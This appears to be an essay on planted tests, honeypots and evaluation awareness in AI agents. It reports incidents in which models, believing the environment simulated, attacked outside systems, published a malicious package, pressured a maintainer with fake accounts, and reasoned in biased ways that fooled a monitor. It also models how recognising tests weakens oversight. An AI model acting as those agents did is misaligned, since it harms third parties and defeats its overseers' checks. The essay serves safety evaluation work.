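*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* combines planted tests in real internal codebases for alignment research with Gram, an automated system that places Google's Gemini models in simulated workplaces. It found that evaluation awareness sometimes made the models behave more safely and sometimes less safely. The post attributes much of the sabotage to role-playing and to excessive pursuit of the task. Such an eager agent can gain g in a test, so suspecting that it is being tested could make it behave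 worse.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

The strongest evidence of that danger comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must find hidden data on a practice target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

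In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model entered one company's live database using login details that the company had leaked. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated.

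Anthropic first took that reasoning at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but later tests changed its view. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record, and the copy judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent of them as real.

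The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan and strengthened the signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

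The condition can explain this pattern. An agent with m = 6, f = 0 and g = 5 acts whenever p is above one sixth. If evidence lowered p from 0.95 to 0.3, the agent would describe its surroundings differently but still act. Certainty that the target was real would stop it.

A fixed set of payoffs can't explain another of Anthropic's results. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The reminder was equally true in both cases, and the stakes were the same. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started.

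Momentum may also affect the belief p. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, about 88 percent of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. Later in the same record, the share fell close to zero. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the honeypot game, an attacker forms its belief from evidence and then weighs its payoffs. Here the gain from finishing the task seems to have influenced the belief, so better evidence may not correct it.

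### A belief that changed the outcome

A second incident gives clearer evidence that a model's beliefs can drive its behavior. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut that machine down. The model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and attacked neighboring systems that belonged to strangers. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

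The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point, so the good outcome was partly luck. Anthropic then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. The table shows how often the model backed off.

| Inserted sentence | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The environment is real | 100% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |

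Believing more strongly that it was in a simulation led this model to do more harm, as the condition predicts when m is greater than f. But inserting words is a drastic intervention because they become part of the model's own reasoning. Ordinary evidence has a much weaker effect.

Anthropic also tested what happens when g falls by telling the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time when replayed from the point where it found its target gone, and within ten turns 40 percent of the time when replayed from the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times but had no way to do so, though the testers could have provided one with almost no effort.

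An agent didn't need to believe it was in a simulation to do harm. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. For an agent like this, m matters only when the agent believes it lacks permission, so making the surroundings look more real wouldn't help.

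### The British replay

In a separate incident at UK AISI, the internet access was deliberate. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says nobody was harmed.

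In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. Long tasks exceed a model's context window, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

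With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced that number to 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore prevented far more attacks than facts from which the model could have inferred it.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. Their answers were a poor guide to their actions, as with the models in Honeyquest that named a trap and took it anyway. This makes p hard to measure, because researchers usually estimate it from a model's reasoning or answers, and the model may act on a different belief. Mythos 5's answers also depended on the audience. In Anthropic's tests, it acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers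 and in 27 percent when the question was presented as a private note.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. All of them favored the attack by supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was a simulated character, whereas random errors would have supported each side some of the time. For example, the models argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

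The researchers built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning in runs without such an attempt.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
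| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom of the table, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three quarters of its runs ended early when they reached the limit on how much text the model can process.

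Anthropic's own simulated exercises produced much higher rates for the newer models. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including the use of a fake identity, and gave the models no way to solve the task within the rules. Its automated tester also tried to provoke misconduct. The order of the models is therefore more informative than the percentages. In every harmful run, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

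### Two beliefs instead of one

Evaluation awareness combines two beliefs that can have opposite effects on test results. An agent may believe that its surroundings are fake and its actions harmless, which can make a test overstate misconduct in real use. It may also believe that somebody is judging its conduct, which can make the test understate misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two beliefs separately for this reason.

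The condition for acting can separate them too. Let s be the probability that the agent assigns to its surroundings being simulated, and e the probability that someone will catch and penalize misconduct. The agent acts when

g > (1 − s)m + ef.

A higher s always encourages the act and a higher e always discourages it, as long as m and f are positive. The single p in the earlier condition assumes that s and e are equal. For an agent with m = 10, f = 10 and g = 5, which refrained at every value of p, the distinction matters a great deal:

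| What the agent believes | s | e | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work is real and nobody is checking | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | Refrains |
| The work is real and someone is checking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18 | Refrains |
| This is a simulated test of conduct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | Refrains |
| This is a simulated test of skill | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | Acts |

Capture-the-flag exercises encourage the last of these beliefs because they reward breaking into simulated systems. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 often considered whether the services it reached were simulated, but in only 2 percent of runs it raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to its intended limits. Newer Anthropic models raised that possibility much more often and attacked much less.

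Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have become better behaved or better at recognizing such tests. In the condition, either a higher m or a higher e would produce the same result. Telling the two apart would require situations in which the model doesn't suspect anyone is judging it, and those are becoming harder to create.

In OpenAI's models, by contrast, attempted attacks rose along with statements that command results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 made such statements in less than 10 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 89 percent. Their rates of attempted attacks were 0, 7 and 32 percent, respectively. A growing belief that the environment was simulated could explain the rise in attacks, but so could growing skill, since GPT-5.5 had mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. Astra's attacks were outside its instructions whether or not the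 environment was real.

Small changes in wording may also affect s. In the Gemini tests, removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" from the prompts reduced sabotage. The first phrase may have encouraged role-playing, and the second implies that nothing outside the sandbox can be harmed. A company that wants its agents to be careful should therefore tell them that it reviews what they do, rather than hint that their surroundings might be fake.

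### Measuring conduct and deterring misconduct

A company may plant tests to learn how its agents behave when they think a situation is real, which requires tests that look like real work. It may also plant tests to deter misconduct by leaving agents unsure whether they are being tested. In that case, real work has to look as if it might be a test.

If tests and real work look identical, an informed agent's p equals h, the share of opportunities that are tests. The agent with m = 0, f = 10 and g = 5 stays honest when h is above 0.5. This requires few tests relative to the number of tasks, because most tasks offer no opportunity worth taking. If 1,000 of a million tasks contain a real opportunity, slightly more than 1,000 tests are enough.

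A large penalty reduces the number of tests needed much further. If the agent gave full weight to the withdrawal of every copy and f were 1,000 instead of 10, h would only have to exceed 0.5 percent, so six tests among the 1,000 real opportunities would deter it.

When tests deter an agent from misbehaving, the company learns little about what the agent would do if it felt safe. At h = 0.8, the agent with m = 0 passes every test, and so does an agent that would never break the rule. If the company concludes that the tests are unnecessary and cuts h to 0.2, the first agent will start to misbehave once it learns of the change.

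By Bayes' rule, the more often a bad model recognizes tests, the weaker the evidence from a passed test. Suppose that one model in ten has a bad disposition, and that such a model misbehaves in 80 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does. Good models always pass. If the bad model never recognizes a test, a pass lowers the probability of a bad disposition from 10 to about 2 percent. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.3 percent. Ten passes in a row would still leave it at 4.6 percent, even if the model recognizes each test independently. If a model that recognizes one test also recognizes all others of the same design, repeating that design adds almost no evidence.

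A failed test can also mislead, because an agent with m = 10 and f = 2 may misbehave after correctly recognizing a simulation when it would have refrained in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such failures as important evidence, because models also describe real surroundings as simulated. They cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. At that rate, the model would reason as if its surroundings were fake in 7,600 of every million real sessions. Most of those sessions would probably offer no opportunity for serious harm, but the incidents at Anthropic and AISI show what can happen in those that do.

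Convincing tests are hard to build. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an open-source agent, OpenClaw, which it had placed in an isolated environment. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity, despite initial countermeasures. Tests in production code are easier to make convincing because most of what the agent sees is genuine and only the planted opportunity has to be faked.

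Some models also avoid the test by refusing the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. Those refusals provide little evidence of how the models would have behaved if they had accepted.

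A developer can measure first and deter later. Before release, it can use rare, realistic tests without mentioning them. After release, it can tell the agents that some opportunities are planted. This only partly separates the two aims, because a later model may learn about the announced tests from its training data and expect them before release too.

Training can also reduce the need for deterrence. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating carried it out in 38 percent of runs. Such training may raise g, by making the agent value task completion more, or lower m. Either change makes an agent more willing to act, so a company that can remove those environments from training has a remedy that defenders lack against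 outside attackers.

### When almost every alarm is false

One argument for planted credentials is that they rarely cause false alarms. *Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes putting fake passwords and keys where a misbehaving agent would look, but it also explains why an honest agent might touch them. An honest agent usually runs with all of a developer's permissions. It may collect credential files while reading for context, or decide that a key it found would help with its task. The legitimate agent in Ghifiardi's experiment made this kind of mistake when it used a fake key.

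False alarms matter even more here than in the earlier example with 1,000 legitimate sessions for every attack, because bad sessions may be much rarer. Suppose that a company's agents complete a million honest sessions, of which 0.1 percent take the bait, and ten bad ones, of which 80 percent do. The company receives 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones, so 0.8 percent of its alarms are true. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need 168 hours, or about four working weeks, to check them all. To make half the alarms true, the company would have to reduce the share of honest sessions that take the bait to 8 in a million.

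When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents already known, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. The first stage therefore flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs. Anthropic had made that stage deliberately broad, and a planted credential should be far more selective, but few companies could have people read even a small fraction of that many transcripts.

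A second piece of bait can help if honest agents rarely take both. Suppose the company places one in the path of every session that took the first. If the honest sessions among them took the second bait 0.1 percent of the time, about one false alarm would remain, along with 6.4 true ones on average. But an honest session that took the first bait probably has a broad task or a habit of collecting credentials. If one in ten of these sessions took the second, 100 false alarms would remain, and only 6 percent of alarms would be true.

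Whether an alarm is false depends on what the company wants to know. An agent that uses a password nobody gave it has overstepped, even if it meant to help, so the 1,000 alarms reveal 1,000 cases of excessive access. *Honeypots for AI Agents* suggests using such data to set permissions. But each alarm on its own is almost no evidence that a model is secretly working against the company.

False alarms also weaken the large penalty that made deterrence look easy. Suppose withdrawing every copy costs the company W and leaving a bad model in use costs it L. With 125 false alarms for each true one, withdrawing the model after a single alarm is worthwhile only if L is more than 125 times W. An agent that understands this will expect the company to investigate first and usually do nothing more. If only one caught violation in 100 led to withdrawal, the average penalty would fall from 1,000 to 10,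 and the company would again need about one test for each real opportunity.

Investigators can't rely on the agent's explanation to sort the alarms. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage and recklessness. They would have caught two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. An alarm from a planted credential depends on what the agent did, so a mistaken justification can't prevent it. The reviewer then has to check that justification against facts the agent didn't supply, such as which systems the task covered and whether they were real.
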